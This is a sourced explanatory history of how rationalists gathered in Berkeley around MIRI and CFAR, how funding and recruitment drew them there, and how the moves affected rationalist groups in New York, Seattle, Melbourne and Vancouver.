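# The gathering of rationalists in Berkeley and its effects on other local groups and on AI safety work

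## Who are the rationalists, and how did they come to gather in Berkeley?

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who met through LessWrong, a website about how to reason well, and formed local groups in cities around the world. Its largest gathering is in Berkeley, California, across the bay from San Francisco. From the mid-2010s many members moved there, often to do AI safety work, meaning research, policy and organising intended to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some had been running groups elsewhere, and people in New York, Seattle and other cities said the departures weakened or emptied those groups. Members have argued ever since about whether the benefits to the community and to AI safety work justified those losses.

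The community has no agreed creed. Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex became its most influential outlet, described it in 2016 as something closer to a tribe. In a passage that LessWrong's *Rationalist Movement* reproduces, he wrote that its members met reading one site and now tend to "befriend each other, work with each other, date each other". He rejected defining the group by an interest in being rational or by the use of Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence, because both are common outside the group. If that is right, a good part of what the community offers is company, which a reader in a distant city cannot get from the essays.

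### The essays and the first groups

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the rationalist community's formation to between 2006 and 2009, when the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong appeared and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning. Evan Gaensbauer's *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018) dates it to 2008 or 2009, when Yudkowsky split LessWrong off from Overcoming Bias. Gaensbauer organised the rationalist group in Vancouver, and much of his account comes from his own memory or that of friends.

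Yudkowsky had already founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013, according to an entry on the EA Forum. By Yudkowsky's own account, the institute grew faster and attracted more interesting people once he had explained the basics of reasoning. The website and the institute therefore increasingly shared an audience.

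Readers began to meet in person within weeks of LessWrong's launch. Anna Salamon (2009) announced a gathering in *Bay area OB/LW meetup, today, Sunday, March 29, at 5pm*, and Yudkowsky reported getting home from it at 4:08 a.m. A New York meetup followed in April 2009 with about 15 people. LessWrong's *Meetups topic* nevertheless calls New York the oldest chapter, presumably because the people there kept meeting regularly as a group.

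Berkeley's group started later and grew quickly. In March 2011, Lucas Sloan wrote in *Towards a Bay Area Less Wrong Community* that he had been organising meetups in Berkeley for about eight months, and that attendance had grown from seven at the first to about 40 at the latest. He was starting a weekly meeting in a Berkeley café, and two other members were starting one in Mountain View, in Silicon Valley. Sloan presented his post as a follow-up to an account of the New York group, which was then the one other cities copied.

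### Why readers of a site on reasoning came to worry about AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The institute's argument that AI poses such a risk ran roughly as follows. People may one day build a machine with general intelligence that can improve its own program. It would pursue whatever goals it had, and nothing guarantees that those goals would be compatible with human survival. The first such machine could be catastrophic if it had the wrong goals, but would be immensely beneficial if it had the right ones, so someone must work out how to give it the right goals before anyone builds it.

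In February 2011, staff of the institute described this work to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator then in New York. According to the notes Karnofsky (2011) published, one of their main research questions was how to build a system that can keep rewriting its own source code without changing its goal.

The other half of the case rested on the number of lives at stake. In an interview that the blogger xuenay posted, a member named Mike recalled a meetup in Santa Barbara that Anna had proposed while passing through. The next day she sat down with him and argued that billions of people could die, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance that his help would prevent it was worth as much as certainly saving millions. He asked his physics department for a leave of absence, moved to Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, to help with the institute's summer programme, and stayed on. The same elements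 recur in later accounts of people moving to Berkeley: a local meetup, a conversation about existential risk, and then a move to California.

Karnofsky accepted much of the reasoning but declined to endorse the institute. He agreed that AI with the wrong goals was an existential risk, but he doubted that the institute had the right team or that its particular projects would help, and he noted that well-placed experts mostly ignored its arguments. Some supporters had told him that even an infinitesimal probability of success would justify the work. He rejected that as a "Pascal's Mugging", an argument that a vast imagined payoff justifies acting on any probability, however small. The institute's staff said they rejected it too. The two sides disagreed about whether the group's efforts could plausibly shift the odds by anything close to one in a thousand, which is far more than infinitesimal,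 and in 2011 there was very little evidence to settle the question.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, soon took up the same cause. Its membership overlaps heavily with the rationalists'. Gaensbauer recalls that EA brought a worldwide network of thousands of people and, eventually, several billion dollars. He jokes that the rationalists' plan for AI at the time was to read the Sequences and donate to MIRI. In Seattle, and in Vancouver from about 2013, rationalist organisers began to work under the EA name instead.

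### From Santa Clara to Berkeley

The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area well before it moved to Berkeley. LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area*, a reference page with a sourced chronology, dates the first move to February 2005, based on an archived notice from the institute. In the notice, the institute announced that it had moved to Silicon Valley, where Yudkowsky had been since February, to have closer contact with donors and look for staff and collaborators. According to Timelines Wiki, under Tyler Emerson, executive director from 2004 to 2009, the institute started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and won the support of the investor Peter Thiel.

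The institute first tried bringing readers together under one roof in the summer of 2009, when 15 LessWrong readers shared a large house in Santa Clara to work on projects meant to reduce existential risk. That December, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009) invited more people to join at any time of year and to think about what to do with their lives. Jasen Murray, who had organised the New York group through its first year, left in April 2010 to run the programme. He may be the first local organiser whom the institute drew to California.

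The move to Berkeley began that autumn. In *Bye Bye Benton*, Jasen (2010) announced on 9 November that the institute was moving the fellows programme to a larger and more permanent location in Berkeley, and that November would be its last month in the Santa Clara house. He did not explain the choice of Berkeley. The move took a while. A reader who hoped to visit in January 2011 posted *Where in the world is the SIAI house?* and learned that the programme was in temporary quarters. Sloan's meetups had been running in the city since about mid-2010, so the fellows joined an existing local group.

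The institute was still tiny. According to Karnofsky's notes, it spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel had given $250,000 of that, between a third and a half. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and Salamon $36,000, while the fellows got room and board and in some cases $1,500 a month. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had recently become a donor too, after spending several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas. *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity* lists seven staff and a payroll of about $350,000 in late 2011.

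The second organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), came out of the first and runs workshops that teach reasoning and decision-making techniques. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* says Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, its organisers held three short camps between May and July of that year and legally adopted the name on 10 July. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) listed the launch among August's events. Gaensbauer says the community itself built CFAR in a way that it never built MIRI.

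For some months MIRI and CFAR shared a cramped office on the edge of Berkeley. At the end of June 2013 they took over a floor on Addison Street, half a block from the downtown train station and two blocks from the university. MIRI (2013) gave reasons for this move. It wanted to get to know Berkeley's professors and students, and noted that the university ranked first in the world in mathematical logic, the field closest to its own research. It also expected both organisations to benefit from contact between their communities. From then on, people who came to Berkeley for a CFAR workshop were close to MIRI, the institute doing the AI research.

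GiveWell had finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. 80,000 Hours, an EA group that gives career advice, moved to the Bay Area from Britain in 2016 and went back in 2019. A commenter on *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* says that MIRI and GiveWell both came to be near their funders. The 2005 notice at least partly supports this for MIRI, but the comment is the only source for the claim about GiveWell.

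The largest sums came later, from institutions. By June 2022 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in GiveWell, had given MIRI almost $15 million and CFAR more than $3.5 million, according to the two recipients' entries on the EA Forum. MIRI's grants total about 30 times what it spent in a year around 2011.

Meanwhile, Yudkowsky and other leading writers left LessWrong, the website that had started the movement, and its first era wound down around 2014. A small team began reviving it in 2016 and 2017. In between, the groups that had grown up around the site carried on with less to hold them together, according to the site's own history of the movement. Most local groups had no organisation with paid staff and an office during those years, but Berkeley had two. This may have made Berkeley more of a centre, though nobody seems to have tested the idea.

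### Where they live, and how many there are

Here, "Berkeley" means the city and its East Bay neighbours, especially Oakland. "Bay Area" also covers San Francisco, across the water, and the South Bay, which includes Santa Clara, Mountain View and the rest of Silicon Valley. Newcomers tend to confuse the two, and maia (2023) wrote *PSA* to correct them. Maia, who had lived in San Francisco, reported that rationalists leave it for Berkeley and Oakland just as they leave more distant cities, and more easily because the move is shorter. The train takes about 45 minutes, which is long enough to keep people away from an evening event. One San Francisco resident replied that the city had enough rationalists and effective altruists to make a community, and had the big AI companies, but agreed that Berkeley and Oakland had more of the deeply committed. The same resident thought the South Bay had lost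 almost everyone.

Events are also concentrated around Berkeley. *Index of rationalist groups in the Bay July 2024* (2024) lists weekly dinners near the Berkeley campus, brunches in South Berkeley and a choir that rehearses near North Oakland, while San Francisco has a monthly meetup.

As for numbers, there is one estimate with its working shown. It comes from mingyuan (2020), in *Location Discussion Takeaways*, a post from November 2020 about whether the community should leave the Bay Area, and it describes the time before the pandemic. The method was to count group houses, homes that several unrelated adults share. Mingyuan knew of about 30 in Berkeley and about 8 in San Francisco, assumed five people to a house, and assumed that half the community lived in such houses:

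(30 + 8) × 5 = 190 people in group houses

190 ÷ ½ = 380 people in all

Mingyuan thought this number was probably low and wrote "at least 400". Mingyuan rounded up because organisers had sold nearly 300 tickets for the 2019 winter solstice gathering, the community's main yearly event, and because open meetups and parties usually drew about 150 people, not always the same ones. Friends had also tried several times, for fun, to draw all the social and professional ties in the community, and the result was always a single connected network.

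The count of houses is probably the most reliable part of the estimate, since it comes from someone who knew the community well. The two multipliers are guesses. If a third of members lived in group houses, the total would be 570, and if two thirds did, it would be 285. Assuming four people to a house instead of five gives about 300. There is also no rule for whether to count the many people who work for an EA organisation or come to a party now and then. Ticket sales are a limited check, because visitors and partners buy tickets and some members stay at home. Mingyuan, who worked for MIRI, was also arguing in the same post, in a personal capacity, that the community should stay in the Bay Area, and a larger community would strengthen that case. 400 is not a bad estimate, but anything from about 300 to 600 would fit the same evidence.

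The figure also covers the whole Bay Area. On the same assumptions, Berkeley's 30 houses represent about 300 people, and San Francisco's eight represent about 80.

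## Was there a campaign to bring people to Berkeley?

The argument about recruitment to Berkeley took off in 2017, prompted by a post on another subject, *The Craft is Not The Community* (Constantin, 2017). Sarah Constantin, herself a Berkeley rationalist, described the group as a haven for people who did not fit in elsewhere. She was glad of it, and lived on a street where her neighbours were friends. But she thought the group did badly at projects aimed at the outside world, and advised members to pursue those elsewhere and by the outside world's rules.

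Zvi Mowshowitz (2017), responding from New York in *What is Rationalist Berkley's Community Culture*, took Constantin's description as very bad news. He wrote that many of the ablest members were leaving their own cities, "hollowing out and devastating their local communities", because they thought those groups existed to supply Berkeley with people. When they were not being careful, they said "rationalist community" to mean the people in Berkeley. Once there, they settled into a pleasant life and drifted away from the work that had justified the move. Mowshowitz relied on Constantin for this account of life in Berkeley, and said that residents could judge it better than he could. His knowledge of the departures came from New York and from organisers he had met in other cities.

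In a later comment, which Gaensbauer reproduces, Mowshowitz went further, writing that Berkeley was "actively preventing the formation of, and destroying" other communities. "Actively" implies somebody meant to do it. Whether anybody did depends on the route to Berkeley: paid work, workshops and visits, invitations from friends, or a general belief that a serious rationalist would move there.

### Jobs and grants

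Deliberate recruitment is easiest to document where someone paid for it. Open Philanthropy, the main funder, started making large grants to the Berkeley organisations in 2016. The first general grant to MIRI came in August of that year, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* by Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) announced a far larger grant to OpenAI, the AI laboratory across the bay in San Francisco.

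| Date | Recipient | General support | Term | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | CFAR | $1,035,000 | 2 years | Good Ventures |
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | not given | Good Ventures |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2018 | CFAR | $1,000,000 | 2 years | Good Ventures |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Open Philanthropy |

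The grants to MIRI and CFAR in the table come to about $8.9 million, less than a third of what OpenAI got.

When Open Philanthropy explained its first grant to CFAR, it said it was mainly interested in the workshops because they introduced people to effective altruism, or tied them to it more closely, and it hoped some would change careers as a result. It called this "pipeline-building". The grant included $100,000 for workshop scholarships. When Open Philanthropy renewed the grant, it said it would judge CFAR mainly on evidence that its programmes had improved people's careers in this way.

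Open Philanthropy was paying to bring people into a field, and it showed much less interest in where they lived, though much of the field had its offices around San Francisco Bay. None of the follow-up questions it set for the first grant concerned where participants came from, whether they moved, or what became of the groups they left. It also put $120,000 of that grant into an eight-day summer programme in Europe for mathematically gifted school students, an unlikely choice if the aim was to bring people to Berkeley. It was also unsure that MIRI was a good place to send anyone. It credited a 2015 summer programme that CFAR ran for MIRI with recruiting researchers, but after evaluating MIRI it sharply lowered its estimate of how valuable those recruits were.

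MIRI's own recruiting was more focused. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) described the October 2017 grant as by far the largest contribution the institute had ever received. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) said the institute wanted exceptional software engineers and could expand its research team quickly if it found the right people. By the following summer, MIRI (2018) was calling this recruiting its "biggest-ever hiring push".

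MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports a target of ten new research staff by the end of 2019. It also reports spending of just over $3.75 million in 2018, up from a budget of $2.1 million the year before. The money went to eight all-expenses-paid workshops, nine research interns who stayed about two and a half months each, better pay, and a larger office in Berkeley, which went about $300,000 over budget to secure and fit out. Legal fees for staff visas also cost more than planned, so at least some staff came from abroad.

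Despite all this, MIRI counted only three new research staff in 2018. Of that year's workshop participants, one joined full time, four became interns, about ten had good prospects of joining within a year, and several went to other safety organisations. These numbers are reasonable for a small, selective institute, but far too small to explain the loss of members that organisers in several cities were reporting.

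The appeal that accompanied MIRI's hiring push said little about place. *2018 update* (2018) told programmers that they needed no doctorate or research experience. It offered them important problems, serious colleagues and some fun, but did not list life in Berkeley among the attractions. For readers who found MIRI's outlook strange, it suggested more reading, a workshop, or "just hanging out with folks in or near MIRI" as ways to get used to it, though the last would be hard to do from far away.

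In the same document, MIRI announced a policy that probably did more to favour people in Berkeley: it would keep most of its new research private by default. It accepted that it would get less help from visitors, remote scholars and researchers elsewhere, and it invited outsiders who shared its interests to get in touch and perhaps join. Its main reasons were that the research might also help people build more powerful AI, and that researchers think more freely when they don't have to consider who will read the result. None of its reasons concerned geography, but the policy left people in other cities with less research to follow from home. Working for MIRI did not always require living nearby, as it had long treated one contractor in Canada as full-time staff.

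### What visitors saw

Raymond Arnold was driving across the country to live in Berkeley when he commented on Mowshowitz's post. He wrote that he had heard about the quarrels there, but that every time he visited he noticed "a palpable buzz in the air", a sense that saving the world was a normal thing to attempt. He said this buzz had changed his life. He did not mention a job offer or an invitation.

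Many people got the same impression from a CFAR workshop. Two of Gaensbauer's friends in Vancouver attended an early one, lived in the Bay Area for several months in 2013, and came home full of stories. They persuaded Gaensbauer and several others to go, and this group also came back delighted. Gaensbauer then tried to get his friends to build something similar at home, but most of them concluded that it couldn't be done. They became depressed, partly because they were Canadians and couldn't easily move to the United States.

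A reader called stardust, who knew Berkeley, replied that Gaensbauer had confused the workshop with the city, and that the thriving community he imagined existed only at workshops. People in Berkeley also had a slump after workshops, stardust said, because CFAR built up intense friendships over a weekend and then dropped them. Another commenter thought this was unfair to CFAR, since any good summer camp has the same effect and nobody knows how to prevent it.

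Gaensbauer largely accepted the correction. He noted that people from elsewhere came to town for workshops, reunions and conferences, then went home and described the place as they had found it that week. Someone who visits three times a year, always for an event, will think Berkeley is like that all the time. This sampling error can happen without anyone recruiting, and it also affects people who never visit, since they hear only the stories.

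Workshops evidently led some people to move to California but made others better organisers where they were. A New York member who attended a workshop for CFAR mentors in March 2018 went home determined to improve his group's Tuesday meetups. Within a few months the group had met several new people, found a second venue in a penthouse and hosted a famous writer. New York had a large pool of potential members, which may have made it easier to be optimistic there than in Vancouver.

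By 2018 people were also competing to get in. The summer fellows programme that MIRI and CFAR ran together drew more than 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 applications for 20 places the year before.

### Invitations from friends

Most of the testimony about pressure concerns individuals. Gaensbauer quotes an unnamed commenter on Mowshowitz's post who found recruitment to Berkeley "very aggressive". The commenter understood why anyone would want more rationalists nearby, but thought trying to move everyone into one city was overkill.

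In the discussion under Gaensbauer's post, Mowshowitz said he did not know how to make people stop trying to recruit him or his wife "every chance they get". He said he had refused in the strongest terms and written several articles on the subject, but the attempts continued, most recently the day before, and had caused his family stress and real damage. He said he had stopped investing in the New York group because he expected Berkeley to raid whatever he built.

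A commenter from New York in the thread described someone whom San Francisco had "raided" from the city. This person claimed to be working for the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, and then recruited more New Yorkers. But the recruiter also said that the Centre was keen to support community spaces, and was enthusiastic about having one in New York. If the story is accurate, the recruiter was not trying to move everyone out of New York.

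Mowshowitz is a good witness to what people said to him and his wife, and nobody in the thread disputed his account. But he did not say who the recruiters were or whether they were acting for an employer, and the other two accounts are anonymous or second-hand. Gaensbauer, who collected such stories, found that some groups felt much more pressure than others. One commenter objected to the word "raiding", arguing that people who move have decided to do so.

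Friendship and recruitment overlapped. MIRI told interested readers to talk to anyone they already knew on the staff, and let them nominate friends for its workshops. Salamon, who had talked the physics student Mike into coming to Santa Clara years before, was now CFAR's president, sat on MIRI's board and helped run its recruiting events. A conversation with someone like her could be both friendly advice and part of a hiring drive. Most people in Berkeley had no such role, but they had a reason to want their friends to move there because they would see them more often.

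### The idea that serious people move

The commenter who called the recruitment aggressive was describing both an invitation and the attitude that anyone who did not want to come as soon as possible was not "*really* rational", and so not worth talking to. Gaensbauer said that Vancouver had felt just like that. Nobody there had to be told, because members had absorbed a set of beliefs that favoured moving to Berkeley: an ambitious person should become good enough for a job at an organisation working on existential risk, those jobs were in Berkeley, and funders would not keep a project going anywhere else.

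Mowshowitz did not accept the last belief, at least as it applied to technology money. He wrote that the Bay Area had the most, but that many other places had plenty, and the community would get more overall by spreading out. He thought that Bay Area investors used the line "if you're not in the Bay you're not serious" to force people to come, and that the community was doing something similar. The commenter he was arguing with asked how anyone was forcing people, beyond declining to give them money and attention. Distance makes every project a little harder to coordinate, which is reason enough for a funder to prefer people nearby. A refusal to move is also weak evidence about how committed someone is.

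The second explanation is more likely for most funders, if only because it requires fewer assumptions about them. But it would have been little comfort to an organiser in Vancouver, because a small preference for nearby projects has the same effect whether or not anyone intends it. The effect also grows, since every person who moves makes the next project easier to run in Berkeley and harder to run in the place they left. The belief that no local project will get funding can also do harm when it is false, because organisers who are convinced of it do not apply.

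Not all members urged people to move. One former resident said in the same thread that he never had trouble telling people not to come, and called it irrational to think that being rational required living in an expensive, overcrowded city. Another commenter, who hosted the New York meetups in his apartment, did not tell everyone to move, but thought that people whose social lives revolved around the community would probably be happier if they did.

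### Gathering first and spreading later

Another commenter saw the concentration as a stage in the movement's growth. He argued that new religions without state backing usually begin small and in one place, and grow later, once their members have spent enough time together that expansion does not fragment the group. His examples were the Jews in the desert, the Puritans who sailed to North America and the Mormons who settled Utah. He thought being a rationalist outside Berkeley in 2018 was probably like being a Mormon outside Utah a century earlier, which was unpleasant but part of a phase that made later growth possible. He did not think anyone had planned the concentration, and he offered the comparison only as an interesting parallel.

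The Mormon case does fit the outline, since the church gathered in Utah from 1847 and later became worldwide. But it gathered because its leaders taught converts overseas that coming to Utah was a religious duty. From 1849 they also ran a fund that lent migrants the cost of the journey. By about 1900 they were telling converts to stay at home and build up congregations there. Emigration had badly depleted the British congregations by then. The Mormons therefore had a campaign of the kind Mowshowitz accused Berkeley of having, and they also had leaders with the authority to end it.

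Berkeley had nobody in that position. In the same discussion, a reader was still asking for a volunteer organisation to advise new groups and write material for them, and Gaensbauer was only starting to talk to people about creating one. Without such an organisation, there was no obvious way to get from the first stage to the second. The Mormons had also fled mobs and hostile state governments, which gave them a reason to live together that rationalists in Seattle did not have.

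The choice of examples is also a problem. Early Christianity spread through the Roman Empire in scattered congregations, and it outgrew every movement on the list. The commenter mentioned it, but said that it perhaps proved the rule because it produced a different sort of community. It is hard to see what would count against the rule if a successful scattered movement does not. The list also omits movements that gathered in one place and then died out.

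He also objected that people worried about existential risk may not have time for a slow first stage. Gaensbauer agreed, and wanted to find a way to spread faster than religions do. Short timelines can equally support the opposite policy, since someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years may be willing to use up every local group to staff the work now. Another commenter, who argued for more medium-sized hubs, allowed for that exception.

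### Who was in charge

Gaensbauer blamed Berkeley for a good deal, but he thought it pointless to act as though some central agency there were conspiring to plunder everyone else. He wrote that recruiting the best people from other cities faster than those cities could replace them had become the growth strategy "by default". Much of the pull came from effective altruist funding rather than from the rationalists, and some Berkeley members complained that it was drawing away their own friends' attention too.

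His best argument is that if Berkeley had been acting as one agent, self-interest would have led it to look after the groups that supplied its members. It lost people every year and would run short of replacements if those groups collapsed. Yet as far as he knew, virtually nobody was even monitoring them. A short-sighted planner might have neglected them too, but it is easier to believe that each employer wanted staff, each resident wanted friends nearby, and nobody was counting how many people left other places.

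MIRI's hiring push, which had a target, a budget and a yearly count of results, can fairly be called a campaign, as can the workshops that MIRI and CFAR ran to find recruits. Those efforts aimed at a few dozen researchers and engineers. The wider migration to Berkeley was not a campaign, since most people seem to have come for reasons that no organisation controlled. For Mowshowitz this was arguably worse than a campaign, because he could not ask anyone to stop it.

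## What happened to the groups in New York, Seattle, Melbourne, Vancouver and London?

The history of the groups that lost members to Berkeley comes mostly from people's memories. The fullest account is *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, in which Gaensbauer describes New York, Seattle, Melbourne and Vancouver. He saw events firsthand only in Vancouver, his own city. For New York he relied on Mowshowitz, who was there. He pieced together Seattle's history from a distance, and he discussed Melbourne with people who had moved to Berkeley. He asked members in Seattle and Melbourne to correct him, and one person from Seattle did.

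He had also heard of groups that collapsed completely and took years to recover, if they ever did, but New York is the only one he names. A group that has lost all its members has nobody left to write its history or answer a blog post, so the groups below are probably not the worst cases. By his account, all four were active in 2018.

### New York

The New York group began in April 2009, when the economist Robin Hanson, who ran Overcoming Bias, organised a meetup while in town for a conference. According to LessWrong Wiki's *NYC meetup group* (2018), a history by members, Jasen Murray became the organiser because he most wanted the group to exist. The first meetings were irregular. In August, Murray promised to be at a set place for at least two hours twice a month, and several people started coming every time, partly because they liked him.

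The New York group did well after Murray left for California. Will Ryan took over, made the meetups weekly, moved most of them from a diner to a private home, and banned long discussions of advanced AI. In October 2010 he told everyone on the mailing list to reply or be removed. More women started coming, and a member named Andrew Rettek began a series of public lectures on the Sequences. After a summer solstice party, apparently in 2011, a member who had recently moved to the city announced in *New York Less Wrong* that the group would add Saturday meetups to the Tuesday ones and hold a larger party about once a month.

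What happened next is harder to establish. In an exchange that Gaensbauer reproduces, Mowshowitz wrote that most of the New York group's leading early members had ended up in Berkeley, and that this caused the group to "outright collapse for years before recovering". He added that Berkeley had just caused a second crisis by drawing away two vital members, and that the group nearly lost its only shared space as a result.

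The members' history omits the years when any collapse would have happened. It skips from late 2010 to November 2017, when, according to LessWrong Wiki, the group was "still going strong". Members wrote the page to attract newcomers, so they had no reason to dwell on bad years. In late 2017 the weekly meetups drew 7 to 15 people, no more than the first one in 2009, although the group had once needed a second meeting each week. This fits Mowshowitz's story of a group that shrank and then recovered. But New York also held a yearly solstice event that drew hundreds of people from other cities, so the group was not starting again from nothing.

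The history does support his account of the second crisis. It expresses regret at parting with "Raymond and Grace", who had left for California and are probably the two people Mowshowitz meant. Raymond is Raymond Arnold, who drove to Berkeley in 2017. Mowshowitz did not explain how their departure endangered the space, but the group met in members' homes, and in 2018 in one active member's apartment, so it could lose its venue whenever a host moved away.

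The evidence for how many leading members went to Berkeley comes mostly from Mowshowitz. Murray, Arnold and Grace certainly went to California. Mowshowitz also mentioned losing "Sarah+Andrew", presumably Constantin and Rettek, but he attributed that to the failure of MetaMed, a start-up that did medical research for patients. The wiki lists five more former members, including Ryan, but does not record where they went. Mowshowitz was well placed to know, and by 2018 the group had lost its first two organisers, but he was angry when he wrote, and people were still pressing him to move.

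Other New Yorkers in the discussion under Gaensbauer's post disagreed about how much this mattered. One agreed with Mowshowitz that the group "keeps getting gutted". The member who hosted the meetups kept holding them, but said it felt pointless to build a community outside Berkeley, since a committed rationalist would probably move there before long. To show what it was like to keep losing friends, he quoted an organiser from an unnamed group who had given up after a decade. The organiser said that their friends had all moved away, and that the new members were about ten years younger and would go to Berkeley too as soon as they became capable of anything.

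The most cheerful reply came from the member who had returned from the workshop for CFAR mentors determined to improve the Tuesday meetups. He is probably Jacob Falkovich, since he lists Putanumonit, the name of Falkovich's blog, among the places where he has met people. He understood why Mowshowitz did not want to invest in the group but did not think the reaction was inevitable. His wife and several of his best friends had come to New York from the Bay Area, and he asked whether people there should complain that New York was draining them. He expected most people to move between cities several times over a few decades as their jobs and schools changed. In the meantime, his work on the group made the next Tuesday meetup better.

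The member's reply is a fair answer to Mowshowitz's despair, but it does not contradict his history of the years before, because it covers only a few good months in 2018. The arrival of several friends from California also does not show that New York gained as many organisers as it lost. The reply does show that someone else was willing to do the work after Mowshowitz stopped, which was possible in a city as large as New York and might not have been in a smaller one.

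The group was still meeting every Tuesday some years later, when MIRI was considering moving out of the Bay Area. Tristan H, who has sometimes run meetups, called the weekly gatherings a great foundation for a social life. They usually took place in members' apartments, and the hosts did not want to publish their addresses, so newcomers had to apply to join a mailing list by writing something in a blank box. The organisers accepted almost everyone, but the box had nearly put Tristan off when he first visited, and he thought an easier procedure would help with recruiting. An off-putting application is a bigger problem for a group that regularly has to replace members who leave than it is for most clubs.

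### Seattle

According to Gaensbauer, the Seattle group did well under the EA name until AI safety became a mainstream concern and money reached the Berkeley organisations. It then lost at least six members in less than two years, including some organisers and other veterans. Its reading group, which had worked through all the Sequences, stopped meeting regularly for more than a year, and little else happened reliably. The rationalists and the effective altruists in effect merged to survive. By 2018 they were thriving again, although people were still leaving for Berkeley. Gaensbauer suspected that Seattle had lost more people than any other group, because it was excellent and close to the Bay Area, and that only its size had saved it.

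If a weekly meetup the size of New York's lost six regulars, attendance would fall by 40% on its busiest nights and by more than 80% on its quietest. Organisers are also harder to replace than other members, because someone has to find the room, choose the topic and turn up every week.

The founder of the reading group remembered these years differently. Seattle once had a LessWrong meetup, the founder wrote, but it turned into an EA meetup, and for a while there was nothing else. The founder attended a CFAR workshop in January 2015, started the reading group later that year, and also set up a Facebook group for Seattle rationalists. The community grew. The founder left Seattle in late 2016, handed the reading group over to capable people, and believed it had met every week since without a significant break. By 2018 the city had several rationalist group houses. People had left for Berkeley,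 and the founder thought the membership might be quite different as a result.

Gaensbauer thanked the founder and edited his post, but left in the claim that the reading group had stopped for over a year. Neither is an ideal witness, since Gaensbauer lived in Vancouver, and the founder had already moved away and allowed that there might have been a break nobody had mentioned. The founder's account is still more reliable on this point, because the founder had run the group and knew the people who took it over. Gaensbauer may have heard about the earlier period, when Seattle had only EA meetups, and dated it too late. If so, the longest interruption in Seattle came before the large grants to Berkeley began in 2016, and happened because the local organisers had changed causes.

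The departures are less doubtful, because both accounts include them, although only Gaensbauer gives a number. The accounts also agree that Seattle had an active community in 2018, so they disagree about how bad things got in between.

### Melbourne

Melbourne probably had the most to lose. According to Gaensbauer, its rationalists had started successful EA non-profits and companies and set up several shared houses before the departures. When he discussed the city with Helen Toner, an Australian who later joined OpenAI's board, she was uneasy that a whole generation had left at once from a community second only to the Bay Area's. Gaensbauer does not date the exodus, but he had met the Melbourne people in Berkeley a few years before 2018, so it probably happened around the mid-2010s.

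Most of those who left thought they had been right to go. They believed they could do a great deal of good, and it was obvious to them that they should be reducing existential risk on the other side of the world. Melbourne had been turning newcomers into capable organisers and founders for years. After talking with Toner, Gaensbauer worried that the city might not produce another generation of them if all the people who did that work had left.

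By Gaensbauer's account, Melbourne's community kept going after a generation of rationalists left. The city's EA group began to organise independently at about the same time, and it sustained the community together with the rationalists who had stayed. Gaensbauer had the impression that Melbourne was doing well in 2018, and considered it a lucky exception. He does not say whether any meetups, houses or projects closed when the generation left.

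The people he mentions talking to had all left, and people who leave have some reason to hope that they did no harm. Toner's unease is therefore more persuasive than the others' confidence, since she had nothing to gain by it. The account also lacks the views of anyone who stayed in Melbourne. Gaensbauer asked past and present members to add their view, but none of the replies discusses the subject.

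Melbourne still had a rationalist group years after the exodus. *Meetups Everywhere 2022* (2022), a worldwide list of gatherings for readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's successor to Slate Star Codex, includes one at a bar in Melbourne's Federation Square that September. The organiser described the hosts as "officially the Less Wrong Melbourne social meetup group", which met once a month for casual discussion and beer. But one willing person can keep a monthly evening in a bar going, and it is much less than the companies, non-profits and houses that had made Melbourne the second hub.

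### Vancouver

Few people left Vancouver, and Gaensbauer thought this was mainly because Canadians find it hard to get permanent residence in the United States. The group still declined. After the workshops in California left its members disheartened, many drifted towards the city's EA organisations, and the rest lost their personal ties to the rationalist community. Everyone was still around, he wrote, but his friends were strangely less impressive together than individually. At one point the organising lapsed for almost a year.

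He believed that similar obstacles made groups outside the United States generally more stable. Cheaper university keeps people in their home countries until their mid to late twenties, and by then many have settled. People without a degree or skills that large companies want may also struggle to get a visa and health insurance, which would make moving not worth attempting.

This can only be part of the explanation. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, Canadians in many professions could get temporary permission to work in the United States fairly easily if they had a job offer and the right degree. Australians have also had their own work visa since 2005, and the Melbourne group lost a generation of members. The rules probably held back mainly people who wanted to live among rationalists in Berkeley but had no employer there. A good part of the Vancouver group seems to have been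 in that position.

The group recovered in 2018, and Gaensbauer led much of the recovery. He credited the previous year's arguments about Berkeley with showing his friends that it was not as well run as they had imagined, and so ending their fascination with it. He posted two polls on the group's Facebook page, asking when people were free and what they wanted to do. Facebook showed who had chosen each answer, so he could invite people who wanted to do the same thing at the same time. Other members hosted most of the events. This produced more meetups, and smaller ones, which he thought suited many people better than a large general social evening.

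He also advertised rooms on the page, which helped members set up new shared houses. In one comment he says that Vancouver went from two rationalist houses to four in six months, and in another that it went from one to three in eight months. He wrote that rationalists in Montreal had made similar progress over the same few months, and that organisers in the Czech Republic and the Netherlands had also reported success.

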